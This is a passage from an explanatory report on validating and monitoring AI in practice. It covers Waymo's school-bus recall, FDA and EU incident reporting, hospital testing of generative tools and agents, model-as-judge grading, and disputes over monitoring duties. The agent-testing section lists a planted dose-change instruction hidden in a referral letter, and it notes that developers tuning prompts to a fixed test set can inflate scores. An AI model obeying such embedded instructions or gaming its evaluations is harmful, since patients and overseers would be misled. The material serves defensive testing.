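The dispute is mainly about containment. The district wanted the cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. On 24 November, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating during those hours or planned to (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). FOX 7 Austin reports that Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined to stop. When Waymo announced the recall, it said its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal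 school bus passing*, 2025).

A temporary restriction was the better choice once Waymo cars with the fix had passed school buses, because a pause could be reversed and a child's death could not. Waymo did have some reasonable arguments. Nobody had been hit, and human drivers pass Austin's school buses thousands of times a year. The five violations after 5 November may also have involved cars without the fix, since the update took until 17 November. But violations continued after that date. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test with two cars, and the district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 in all.

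Travis Pickford of the district's police told the Texas Tribune (2026) that people tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning." Unlike human drivers, cars in a fleet share software, so every car can repeat an error until the company changes that software, although one good fix can then correct them all.

The January case probably had a different cause from the one behind the recall. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, the car stopped for the bus and its software sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No," and the car drove on while children were boarding. Five human drivers passed the same bus. The investigators haven't yet determined the probable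 cause, but the sequence suggests that fixing one fault can leave another cause of the same dangerous behaviour in place. Some early violations may also have had a different cause, because the district's videos go back to August, before most cars had the faulty release.

The regulator's latest review covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The cars therefore kept passing buses, but the fix may still have helped. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, so even a much lower rate of violations could produce a larger total over a longer period afterwards. The rate would be more informative, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the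 Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA has kept the total count confidential.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging if true, but citations depend on cameras and police, so they don't capture every violation. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the fix was adequate and could still press for a new or wider recall.

### How well does incident reporting work?

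In the US, device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days, but may choose whether to report a malfunction that hurt nobody.

In November 2024, the FDA's public database held 489 reports about the 691 AI devices the agency had cleared by July 2023, and all of them concerned just 36 devices. The reports described 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Some of the other 655 devices probably failed too, and people likely mistook many of the errors for a clinician's misjudgement. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat an absence of reports as evidence that a tool is safe.

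A large number of reports can be just as hard to interpret. Acclarent added machine learning to TruDi, its navigation system for sinus surgery, in 2021. During the device's first three years or so on the market, before that change, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, the FDA has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, according to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. Aaj TV's *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026) adds that at least ten patients were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

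The number of reports therefore rose from under three a year to about 25. This is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the AI caused the injuries. Surgeons may have used the system more often or become more willing to report problems. The FDA cautions that such reports often lack detail and can't establish fault on their own. Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that Acclarent rushed the technology to market and aimed for only 80% accuracy. To test whether the AI caused the injuries, investigators would need the number of operations before and after the change, and logs showing where the software placed the instruments in each disputed operation.

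Recalls are stronger evidence of a fault, because the maker or the regulator has concluded that something needs correcting. MedTech Dive reports that a 2025 study by Tinglong Dai and colleagues found 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 AI devices. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) counted 43 recalled devices among 903, with a median of 458 days from authorisation to recall. Both results support frequent checks in the first year or two, but they somewhat understate the usual time to recall because many of the devices were too new to have had a late one.

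It is less clear whether better evidence before authorisation prevents recalls. Dai and colleagues found that devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Ren and colleagues estimated that the recall rate was 39% higher for devices missing information about clinical studies, but the 95% interval ran from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high. They also linked recalls to reports of incorrect use, again with a wide interval, so hospitals should report confusing displays and misuse as well as wrong answers.

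In August 2026, ECRI (2026) extended its problem reporting network to AI errors in patient care to collect more of these reports. The first had arrived by November, when ECRI also announced an FDA contract to help evaluate AI devices in use. The reports will be more useful if they give the tool's version, threshold and local settings, the inputs, the output and what the clinician did next, rather than just "AI missed sepsis". Another hospital can then check whether it has the same fault.

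### The EU's duty to report serious incidents

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, usually the companies that develop them, to report serious incidents to national authorities. They must report as soon as they establish that their system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so, and within these limits:

| Incident | Deadline after becoming aware of it |
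|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| A widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

A provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It then has to investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. If an organisation using the system identifies a serious incident, it has to tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

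The duty has little practical effect yet because it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that classify them. Those rules are now due to apply in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Makers of medical AI already have to report serious incidents under the EU's medical device law, with deadlines similar to the AI Act's. That law also covers incidents that might have led to death or serious harm, so a sepsis alert that stopped working for ten days could count even if every patient recovered. The AI Act covers only harm that has happened, which can include a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A lender whose model unlawfully discriminated against applicants might therefore have to report it, but one that caught the same fault before rejecting anybody would not.

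## How are generative and agentic systems validated and monitored?

Hospitals can test generative and agentic tools, but they have to decide for themselves what counts as an error, get experts to read samples, and repeat the tests whenever part of the system changes. Staff can compare a sepsis alert's score with a later diagnosis, but a tool that drafts discharge summaries is harder to check because two good summaries of the same hospital stay may not share a single sentence. An agent, software that carries out a series of actions such as checking a test result and booking an appointment, also changes the hospital's records as it works.

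### Why these tools are harder to test

Most generative tools run on a large language model from another company. The tool's maker adds written instructions (the prompt) and often a search of the patient's record, links to other software and filters that block some answers. A change to any of these can change the output. The FDA has therefore suggested evaluating the finished product rather than the model alone, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. A hospital should do the same, because a model's high score on a medical exam doesn't show that the tool can find the current drug list in that hospital's records.

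A tool's makers may know little about the model they build on. Helsedirektoratet lists this among the concerns the FDA raised in 2024, along with the risk that a tool summarising a conversation will add a diagnosis nobody discussed.

The same input can also produce different outputs. Suppose a tool leaves a patient's penicillin allergy out of one in five drafts from the same record. Testing the record once has an 80% chance of missing the problem, and testing it five times lowers that chance to 33%. The test still needs many patients, because 200 drafts from 40 patients cover only 40 histories.

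One AI tool can do many jobs. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) suggests choosing a few important "user journeys", each with a particular user, goal and series of tasks. One example is a clinician drafting a discharge summary. A hospital that tests this use should approve the tool only for drafting discharge summaries, since the results are weak evidence of how well it answers patients' questions.

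Their proposal, from November 2026, combines benchmarks with fixed answers, grading by a second model and review by human experts. The benchmarks are cheap, but their questions may have leaked into the model's training data. The second model can grade thousands of free-text answers, and developers check both methods against the experts' judgements. The proposal applies all three methods to accuracy, safety and usefulness, from the development of the underlying model through to live use. It cites a review of more than 760 evaluations of language models, which found that they emphasised accuracy too much relative to safety and usefulness. Most of the team work for Google, which makes such models, but their advice is sensible. They recommend that clinical and development teams set pass marks for each use instead of relying on a universal score.

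### A local test of discharge summaries

Suppose a hospital is considering a tool that drafts discharge summaries for doctors to edit and sign. It could first test the tool on 200 randomly chosen recent stays, plus a separate set of difficult ones with many drug changes or transfers between wards. Before anyone reads a draft, a clinician lists the facts each summary must contain, such as allergies, new medicines and pending test results, because readers are otherwise likely to overlook what is missing.

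The raters then compare the tool's drafts with summaries that the hospital's own doctors wrote for the same stays. Both should have the same layout, and the raters shouldn't know which ones the tool wrote. They also need the full patient record, because raters who see only the notes can overrate a tool, as happened in the Nigerian study of health workers.

Some errors can do much more harm than others, so the hospital should set a weight for each type beforehand. The numbers below are invented.

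| Errors per 100 summaries | Weight | Doctors | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing wording or layout | 1 | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong or missing detail, unlikely to affect care | 3 | 40 | 30 |
| Wrong or missing fact that could change treatment | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| Error that could cause serious harm, such as a missing allergy | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total errors** | | **105** | **58** |
| **Weighted total** | | **360** | **430** |

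The tool makes just over half as many errors, but its weighted total is higher because more of its errors are dangerous. The weights are judgements, so the hospital should check how much they affect the conclusion. Here, the tool does worse only if clinicians consider a potentially serious error more than 30 times as bad as a confusing sentence.

The conclusion also depends on very few cases. In 200 summaries, the last type of error would occur twice in the doctors' versions and four times in the tool's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even if raters found no serious errors in 200 drafts, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, or 150 drafts a year in a hospital with 10,000 stays. The raters therefore also need to check the set of difficult stays for dangerous failures.

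In Penda Health's later trial, experts reviewed 1,000 outputs from real use and found that 8% were not safe and appropriate. The margin of error is just under 2 percentage points, compared with nearly 4 for a sample of 200. All these outputs came with red alerts, so 8% isn't the assistant's overall error rate. A tool that summarises records could have a much higher or lower rate.

The hospital should also rate some signed summaries. A tool with imperfect drafts may still be worth using if doctors correct nearly all the dangerous errors, but probably not if they sign drafts after a quick glance.

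### When raters disagree

At least two people should rate each summary independently, because clinicians often disagree about what matters. Suppose two doctors each find an important error in 20 of the 200 summaries, but only 12 summaries are on both lists. They also agree that 172 summaries have no important error, so they agree on 184 overall, or 92%.

That sounds excellent, but two doctors who each picked 20 summaries at random would agree on about 82%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

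Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The doctors should discuss the 16 summaries they disagreed on, clarify the definitions and rate a new batch. A third doctor can settle the remaining disagreements. If kappa stays low, the hospital can't measure small differences between tools, because the results would depend too much on who did the rating.

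### Using a model as judge

Experts can't read every summary once the tool is in daily use. A second language model can grade the summaries against the same written list of errors, if the hospital first checks the model's grades against the experts'. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues prefer a grading model from a different family than the model it grades. The two are then less likely to make the same mistakes, but they still can, just as the five brain-scan models shared many of a commercial tool's errors.

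Overall agreement is a poor way to choose a judge. Suppose the experts find that 20 of 200 summaries contain an important error. A judge that never flags anything agrees with them 90% of the time. The hospital should instead calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, as it would for a sepsis alert. Suppose the judge flags 16 of the 20 bad summaries (80%) and 9 of the 180 good ones (5%). The hospital can then correct the judge's later counts:

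True error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

If the judge flags 14% of next month's summaries, the estimated true error rate is (0.14 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 12%. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 bad summaries to test on, the judge's sensitivity could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, which alone would put the error rate between 10% and 17%. Staff can test the judge on more errors by planting some, for example by changing a dose in a correct summary, though planted errors may be easier to find than real ones.

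The correction works only while the judge's accuracy stays the same. A new version of the tool may make subtler errors that the judge misses, and the reported error rate would then fall even as the summaries got worse. Experts should therefore keep reading a small random sample each month, including summaries the judge has passed.

### Keeping track of versions

A hospital can't interpret its test results unless it knows exactly what it tested. Pinning a version means the vendor keeps supplying the same dated model until the hospital agrees to change. The hospital also has to record the prompt, settings, filters, connected software and the sources the tool searches, because a pinned model with a new prompt can behave quite differently.

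It then keeps a fixed set of local records, with the experts' ratings, and reruns the tool on them after each change, a practice software engineers call regression testing.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New prompt, setting or filter | The fixed set, with experts reading summaries whose grade changed |
| New record template or connected tool | A check of what reaches the model, then the fixed set |
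| New underlying model | The fixed set, a blinded comparison on recent stays and a short silent trial |
| New version of the judge | The judge's grades against the stored expert ratings |

When outputs vary by chance, a hospital comparing two versions should also run the old version twice and compare it with itself. Suppose the new version fixes important errors in 14 of 200 summaries but introduces them in six others. If two runs of the old version disagree on 16 summaries, then 20 disagreements between old and new are not surprising, and the apparent improvement may be due to chance. The hospital can run each version several times and compare the average error rates. It should still examine any dangerous new error individually.

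Reruns can also detect unannounced changes. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a nightly test that the consultancy proposed to the FDA in 2024 to catch a cloud vendor replacing a model without notice. Running about 20 records and having a model grade the results would be cheap, and a clear change would be a good reason to call the vendor. But a test with so few records would miss a slight decline.

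A fixed test set becomes less useful over time because medicines and record templates change. Developers who keep adjusting the prompt to pass the same 200 cases may also improve the score without improving the tool. The hospital can hide some records from developers and add recent ones each year, while keeping a core set for comparison. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues warn that users also change how they write requests as they gain experience, so a test set of early requests may stop resembling real ones.

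A hospital can't pin a model version forever, because vendors retire old models. It should negotiate a notice period longer than its own validation takes. If two doctors rate each of 200 summaries and each rating takes 15 minutes, the ratings take 100 hours. Four doctors with two hours a week each would need more than 12 weeks, so 60 days' notice would be too short. A hospital in that position can pay for more rating time or go back to writing summaries by hand until the new version passes, but it shouldn't switch merely because the old model is being retired.

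### Testing agents

An agent that follows up abnormal test results after patients go home might read the result, check the record, draft a message to the patient and book a repeat test. If it takes ten steps and gets each one right 98% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 82% of the time, assuming its errors are unrelated and it never corrects one. Testing each step separately would make the agent look much more reliable than it is.

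An agent's final result isn't enough to validate it. An agent might book the right test after opening the wrong patient's record, or send a message before checking whether a doctor had already called. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) argues for validating the whole sequence of actions in realistic conditions, because failures often come from interactions among an agent's planning, memory, tools and users. Instructions like "escalate appropriately" are too vague to test, so the hospital has to turn them into specific rules, such as phoning the duty doctor within 15 minutes about a dangerously high potassium result.

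It can then set permissions and try to break them, using a copy of the record system with invented patients.

| Action | Permission | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Read results | Only for patients on today's list | Add a second patient with the same name |
| Send a message | A nurse approves it first | Include a result that calls for a phone call instead |
| Book a repeat test | Automatic, once per patient | Let the booking system save the booking but return an error |
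| Change a medicine | Blocked | Hide an instruction to change the dose in a referral letter |

The record system has to enforce these limits itself. Denying an agent's account permission to change medicines is stronger protection than instructing the agent in a prompt not to change them.

The third test checks whether the agent can recover from an error. If it simply retries after the error message, the patient gets two appointments. A better agent checks whether the first booking exists before retrying, and asks a person if it can't tell. Testers should run each scenario many times and count completed tasks, attempts at forbidden actions, and requests for help. They should also count unnecessary requests, because a nurse who answers dozens a day may start approving them without reading them.

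A silent trial is less informative for an agent than for an alert. If the software blocks the agent's booking, the repeat test never happens and nobody learns how the agent would have handled the result. After testing in the copied system, the hospital can let the agent act on real patients with a person approving each action, then stop requiring approval for actions that are easy to reverse. Once the agent is live, staff can track blocked attempts, retries, refused approvals and actions that someone later had to undo. A sudden rise in steps per task may be an early sign that a connected system has changed.

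There is much less research on how long a successful test of an agent remains valid. Mirto and colleagues sorted 262 papers on agent validation by their main concern. The largest group, 105 papers, was about behaviour, and only 14 (5.3%) were about validity over time. One person chose the papers from 4,767 records, and the count measures the amount of research, not its quality. Four fifths of the papers date from 2025 or 2026, so the balance could change quickly. For now, a hospital should assume that an agent's test results no longer apply when its model, permissions or connected systems change.

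### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper isn't guidance, and according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), formal policy could be months or years away.

The paper would rate each function on two axes. One is how independently it acts, in four levels that Lenz (2026) lists in *Regulating a Moving Target*: non-directive information, information that directs an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. These examples from the paper, as Innolitics reports them, show how the axes combine:

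| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives information or advice** | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| **Acts on its own** | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

The amount of evidence would depend on a function's position on the grid. Makers would first test the finished device on up to ten elements, including whether it recognises emergencies, stays within its intended use and gives consistent answers to rephrased questions. An agent would also have to recognise errors in its tools and stop for human approval before an irreversible action. Makers would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, using one or more of five approaches ranging from old patient data to a prospective study. A model could serve as a judge if it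 met the same standards of independence as a human expert.

The paper doesn't settle which tools count as medical devices. Innolitics thinks documentation tools may not, so a hospital may be drafting its discharge summaries with a product that no regulator has examined. There are few precedents. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, but Innolitics cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes UpDoc as combining a conversational front end with a fixed protocol, so whether it counts as a generative AI device may depend on the definition.

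The agency received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and model developers, supports using two axes but objects that the paper gives no consistent way to place a device on either. It also fears that a small change in a device's description could greatly change the evidence required, which would encourage makers to design around the boundaries instead of the risk. These are strong objections. For example, "Your potassium is high" and "Your potassium is high, which can be an emergency" differ by only a few words, but the second may count as directing an action. The worked examples the Chamber requests would help, as would evidence requirements that increase gradually.

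The Chamber's objection to treating patient-facing tools as riskier is only partly convincing. The main reason for stricter controls, given in Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), is that patients may not have the expertise to notice an error. But the Chamber is right that a tool preparing questions for a patient's next appointment is much safer than one recommending a dose change tonight, because a clinician can correct the first tool's errors.

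ATA Action, a telehealth lobby group, wants the FDA to compare generative AI tools with the care patients would get without them, which may be a wait of several months or no care at all (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). This is a fair way to judge benefit, and it means the same tool could be worth using in a rural clinic but not in a city hospital, so evidence from one wouldn't be enough to decide for the other. Even where the nearest doctor is hours away, a tool that wrongly reassures someone with chest pain could be worse than no tool.

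Lenz's more basic objection is that the paper doesn't explain how makers should derive acceptance criteria when outputs vary. Makers could pass tests of their own design without showing that the device is safe enough. The harm-weighted comparison with doctors' summaries is one possible answer, but it requires someone to choose the weights.

The paper's most consequential idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells testing and regulatory services to makers, strongly supports this because a study before launch covers only one version and one group of patients. Lenz doubts it will happen because the agency has offered similar trade-offs before and been reluctant to make them. The trade would be reasonable for errors that clinicians can see and correct, if the maker had a working monitoring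 system at launch. It would be much riskier for rare, serious errors, because monitoring detects them only after they have reached patients. It is also unclear who would do the monitoring. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to hold makers responsible.

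## Who is responsible for validation and monitoring?

The hospital has to decide whether a tool is safe for its own patients, because only the hospital can compare the tool's output with what happened to those patients. The vendor has to give the hospital the information and technical access it needs, and fix faults that affect many sites. A regulator can compel either of them to act, within its legal powers. In the US, much of this work is nobody's clear legal duty, so each party can assume that another is doing it.

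### What each party can see and do

| | What it knows | What it can do | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The tool's design, its training data, complaints from many sites | Correct or withdraw every copy | Patients' outcomes, and how staff respond to the output |
| Deployer | Its own outcomes, equipment and routines | Change how staff use the tool, or suspend it | The code, the training data, other sites' results |
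| Regulator | Makers' submissions, incident reports, recalls | Demand data, order corrections | Routine figures on how tools perform in use |

Only the hospital could have known that the laboratory in the earlier example had changed its lactate units. The developer is better placed to handle a problem like the mammography upgrade that tripled an AI tool's recalls, because it can hear about it from one screening centre and warn all the others.

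Suppose a faulty update reaches 100 hospitals and each misses five more septic patients a month. Suppose also that each hospital has a 10% chance of noticing in the first month, and that one in five of those that notice tells the vendor. The vendor then gets about two complaints about a fault that has caused 500 extra misses, and may well treat both as local problems. The regulator probably hears nothing, even though every party has done roughly what it thought its job was.

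Hospitals also have a financial reason to wait for each other to test a tool. When Michigan's researchers tested version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model, hundreds of other hospitals could use the result without doing the work. A hospital that expects someone else to publish a study can avoid paying for its own, but if every hospital waits, nobody tests the tool.

Many buyers rely on regulatory clearance instead, which is weak evidence of how a tool performs in practice. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the devices to a registered prospective trial and 12 to a peer-reviewed publication. The rest may still have been tested, since the FDA reviews other test data before it clears a device and the search would have missed unregistered studies. But a hospital usually can't look up a trial of the product it is about to buy.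 Lunde adds that FDA clearance often opens the way to sales in other countries, so hospitals there may be relying on the same limited evidence.

### The dispute in the United States

On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) lists the topics, including performance measures, data sources, how people use the output and what should trigger a reassessment. The request set no new requirements. It drew more than 100 comments, and MedTech Dive reports that hospitals, device makers and patients disagreed about who should do the monitoring.

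**Hospitals** think vendors are mainly responsible. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) supports monitoring but holds vendors responsible for the continuing integrity of what they sell, because hospitals often can't see inside a tool to find its flaws, and many rural and safety-net hospitals don't have the staff to monitor one. The association, which has nearly 5,000 members, wants the FDA to set standards for vendors that cover performance measures, the results that should prompt a closer look, and what vendors must tell users. The American College of Surgeons also wants vendors, not clinicians, to do the work.

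The point about staff is more convincing than the point about hidden code. A clinic with no data analyst can't run a validation study, however good the guidance is, and the association says that many such providers haven't adopted AI at all. Without seeing the code, a hospital can still count how many septic patients an alert missed, though it needs the vendor's help to find out why.

The association also wants the FDA to exempt decision support tools from any new monitoring standards. US law already excludes some of these tools from device regulation, provided a clinician can independently review the recommendation. But if a tool is too opaque for the hospital to find its flaws, a busy doctor probably couldn't review its reasoning either. An exemption would also leave hospitals to monitor these tools without the standards they are asking for.

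**Device makers** say existing controls are enough to monitor AI-assisted devices. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes AdvaMed, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA) and Olympus, which makes endoscopes. All three cite the FDA's quality system rules, which already require makers to collect feedback, handle complaints, control faulty products and correct problems. AdvaMed fears that a separate system for AI would duplicate this work.

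Makers do have these duties, and duplicating their paperwork wouldn't make anyone safer. But a complaints process catches only the problems people report, and staff rarely notice when a sepsis alert misses a patient. Olympus says that makers also analyse device logs. These can reveal crashes and missing inputs, but logs alone can't reveal a missed diagnosis.

MDMA also suggests that locked models, which don't change by themselves after release, may be lower-risk and may not need monitoring. The evidence on drift contradicts this, because the VA's kidney models and the breast-screening tool were both locked when their results got worse.

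**Patients** asked for more openness. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, told the FDA that people experience an AI error as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why their treatment changed. Few monitoring plans count any of these effects. Another commenter, Dan Noyes, wants patients to know when AI plays a part in decisions about their care and when its makers have updated it.

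### Monitoring only the devices that cause concern

As a compromise, Coleman and Pencina (2025) propose in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* to concentrate postmarket surveillance on devices that are both unpredictable and capable of causing serious harm, and leave the rest to the ordinary safety rules. They call a device unpredictable if the same input can produce different outputs, either immediately or months apart. Pencina also helped write the proposal to replace external validation with recurring local validation.

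They divide these devices into two groups:

- **Devices that may adapt over time** would get periodic revalidation. The maker's original test data would be run again to check that the results were still acceptable, at intervals that lengthened if the device proved stable. The hospital wouldn't see the code and the maker wouldn't see patient records.
- **Devices whose design makes their output vary** would get continuous monitoring. Software in the hospital's record system would collect wrong outputs, safety events and signs of decline.

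Hospitals that use the same device would pool summary figures in a shared registry, which would warn the maker, the hospitals and, where appropriate, the FDA. Joining would be voluntary, but Coleman and Pencina expect makers to take part, and one reason is fear of lawsuits. US courts sometimes shield a device maker on the grounds that a doctor, informed of the risks, chose to use the product. Coleman and Pencina argue that this defence wouldn't apply to complex AI that the doctor can't properly assess.

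The proposal is inexpensive, but its definition of unpredictability leaves out the most common problem. A locked tool gives the same answer to the same image every time, so it would count as predictable even after a new scanner had made its answers wrong. Rerunning the original test data wouldn't reveal the errors, because those images came from the old scanner. Coleman and Pencina allow hospitals to add their own data to the tests, but for many tools, testing on local data should be the main test rather than an option.

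The registry is the best part of the plan because it could show who needs to act. If sensitivity falls at one hospital but stays level at the other 39, the cause is probably local, such as a problem with a data feed. If it falls at all 40 in the week after an update, the vendor should investigate. If it falls only at hospitals with one make of scanner, the vendor can warn others before they buy that scanner. No hospital could distinguish these situations using only its own figures.

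### The argument over generative tools

The same argument returned in October 2026, when comments closed on the FDA's paper about generative devices. According to Digital Health Insights, the agency had asked what responsibility health systems have after they deploy such a device. The provider groups that wanted makers held responsible argued that makers are best equipped to evaluate their own products, according to Vaidya. Pennic reports that ATA Action, the telehealth group, also called for makers to be held accountable. The American Medical Association's *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine* calls for risk-based oversight.

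The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents both device makers and health systems, wants post-launch controls to increase with a device's risk. It also asks the FDA for examples of when a silent trial would be good enough evidence to support a device's review. Those examples would also help hospitals, because they have no agreed standard for these trials.

Makers are best equipped to test a model in general, but they can't see whether nurses on a particular ward have stopped responding to its alerts. A reasonable division would have the maker build monitoring into the product and compare results across sites, while each hospital supplied confirmed outcomes and decided whether to keep using the tool. Small hospitals would still need help. The American Hospital Association asks for training, technical assistance and possibly grants, which would help these hospitals more than a rule making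 someone else responsible.

### What the FDA is doing about it

The FDA's main statement on the subject, published as guidance in January 2025, is still a draft. It covers managing AI devices throughout their life, including what makers should submit about monitoring. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that in October 2026 the agency made finalising it a top priority for the following 12 months. The agency also plans to draft advice on generative AI in that time. Final guidance generally isn't binding, so it would set out the FDA's recommendations without creating a new duty to monitor.

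The FDA can already order a maker to study a device on the market under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Coleman and Pencina note that the FDA considers this power limited and says it lacks the resources to use the power much more widely. Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) give the agency some influence over updates, but only when a maker chooses to submit one.

The FDA has also hired ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on 3 December 2026, two weeks after its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, described the work. Health Data Management reports that ECRI is to help develop a framework for measuring devices' performance over time where clinicians use them, and is looking for US hospitals to help build it. Schabacker did not give the contract's value, a timetable or the names of participating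 hospitals.

This could fill a gap. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, points out that more than 1,600 authorised AI devices are available and regulators have no central way to track them after deployment. But a national monitoring system needs more than a method of measurement. Someone would have to collect the outcomes at each hospital, pay for the work and act on the results. If the volunteers are mostly large academic hospitals, the framework may also require data that a rural hospital can't produce. For now, a hospital shouldn't delay its own monitoring in the hope that ECRI will do it.

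### The Joint Commission's guidance

In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance that leaves hospitals with more of the work of validation and monitoring than the American Hospital Association would like. It advises hospitals to get evidence from the vendor before buying a tool, check that the tool suits their own patients, and keep monitoring it afterwards. It also advises them to tell the vendor about problems and to report safety events confidentially so that other hospitals can learn from them.

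The guidance is voluntary, and a hospital doesn't have to follow it to be accredited. It could still have considerable influence, because the Joint Commission accredits most US hospitals, which are used to preparing for its inspections. Clinicians who want a local test can also cite the guidance to a reluctant manager. But it can't oblige a vendor to hand over anything, so a hospital with a weak contract may be unable to follow it.

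### How European law divides the duties

The EU's AI Act assigns the work more clearly. For high-risk systems, Article 72 places duties on the provider (usually the developer), and Article 26 places duties on the deployer.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Collects and analyses performance data throughout the system's life, under a written plan | Monitors the system according to the provider's instructions |
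| Information | Uses data from deployers and other sources | Tells the provider what it finds, where relevant |
| Input data | Describes in the instructions what the system needs | Ensures that inputs under its control are relevant and representative enough |
| Danger | Corrects, disables or withdraws the system | Suspends use and informs the provider and the authorities |

Some of the provider's duties in the table come from other articles. The deployer must also assign oversight to trained people with the authority to carry it out, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

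These duties and the Article 73 duty to report serious incidents are due to apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. EU medical device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products.

The division is sensible, but it has gaps. Article 26 doesn't expressly require a hospital to test a system on its own patients before using it. The hospital's monitoring also depends on the provider's instructions, so vague instructions could lead to poor monitoring by both. Under Article 72, providers are expected to use data that deployers may supply, but they have no right under that article to those data. Six months of logs is also too short for slow outcomes. A bank that wants to know which borrowers defaulted within two years needs to keep its logs for at least that long.

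A deployer becomes a provider in law if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. Moving a threshold within a range the provider planned for probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification, but retraining the model might. A hospital should therefore get the provider's written agreement before it localises a tool.

In Great Britain, stricter rules that took effect in June 2025 require manufacturers to collect and assess evidence about medical devices in use and to report serious incidents faster. The NHS in England has long had separate safety standards for those who make health software and those who deploy it, so hospitals there can't leave all the safety work to the vendor. Harvey (2026) says in *Sharp focus* that in 2026 the UK, like the EU and the US, moved more of its oversight of medical AI from approval into real-world use. This brings further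 monitoring duties and conditional authorisation, in which a product reaches patients while its manufacturer continues to gather evidence. He warns that the change will help only if someone enforces and funds the monitoring. That seems right, because conditional authorisation without proper checks would only make approval easier.

### What US banking worked out

Banks have dealt with this question for longer than hospitals have. In 2011, US regulators issued SR 11-7, which became the standard reference on managing the risks of statistical models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps most of the older ideas, four of which would be useful to a hospital.

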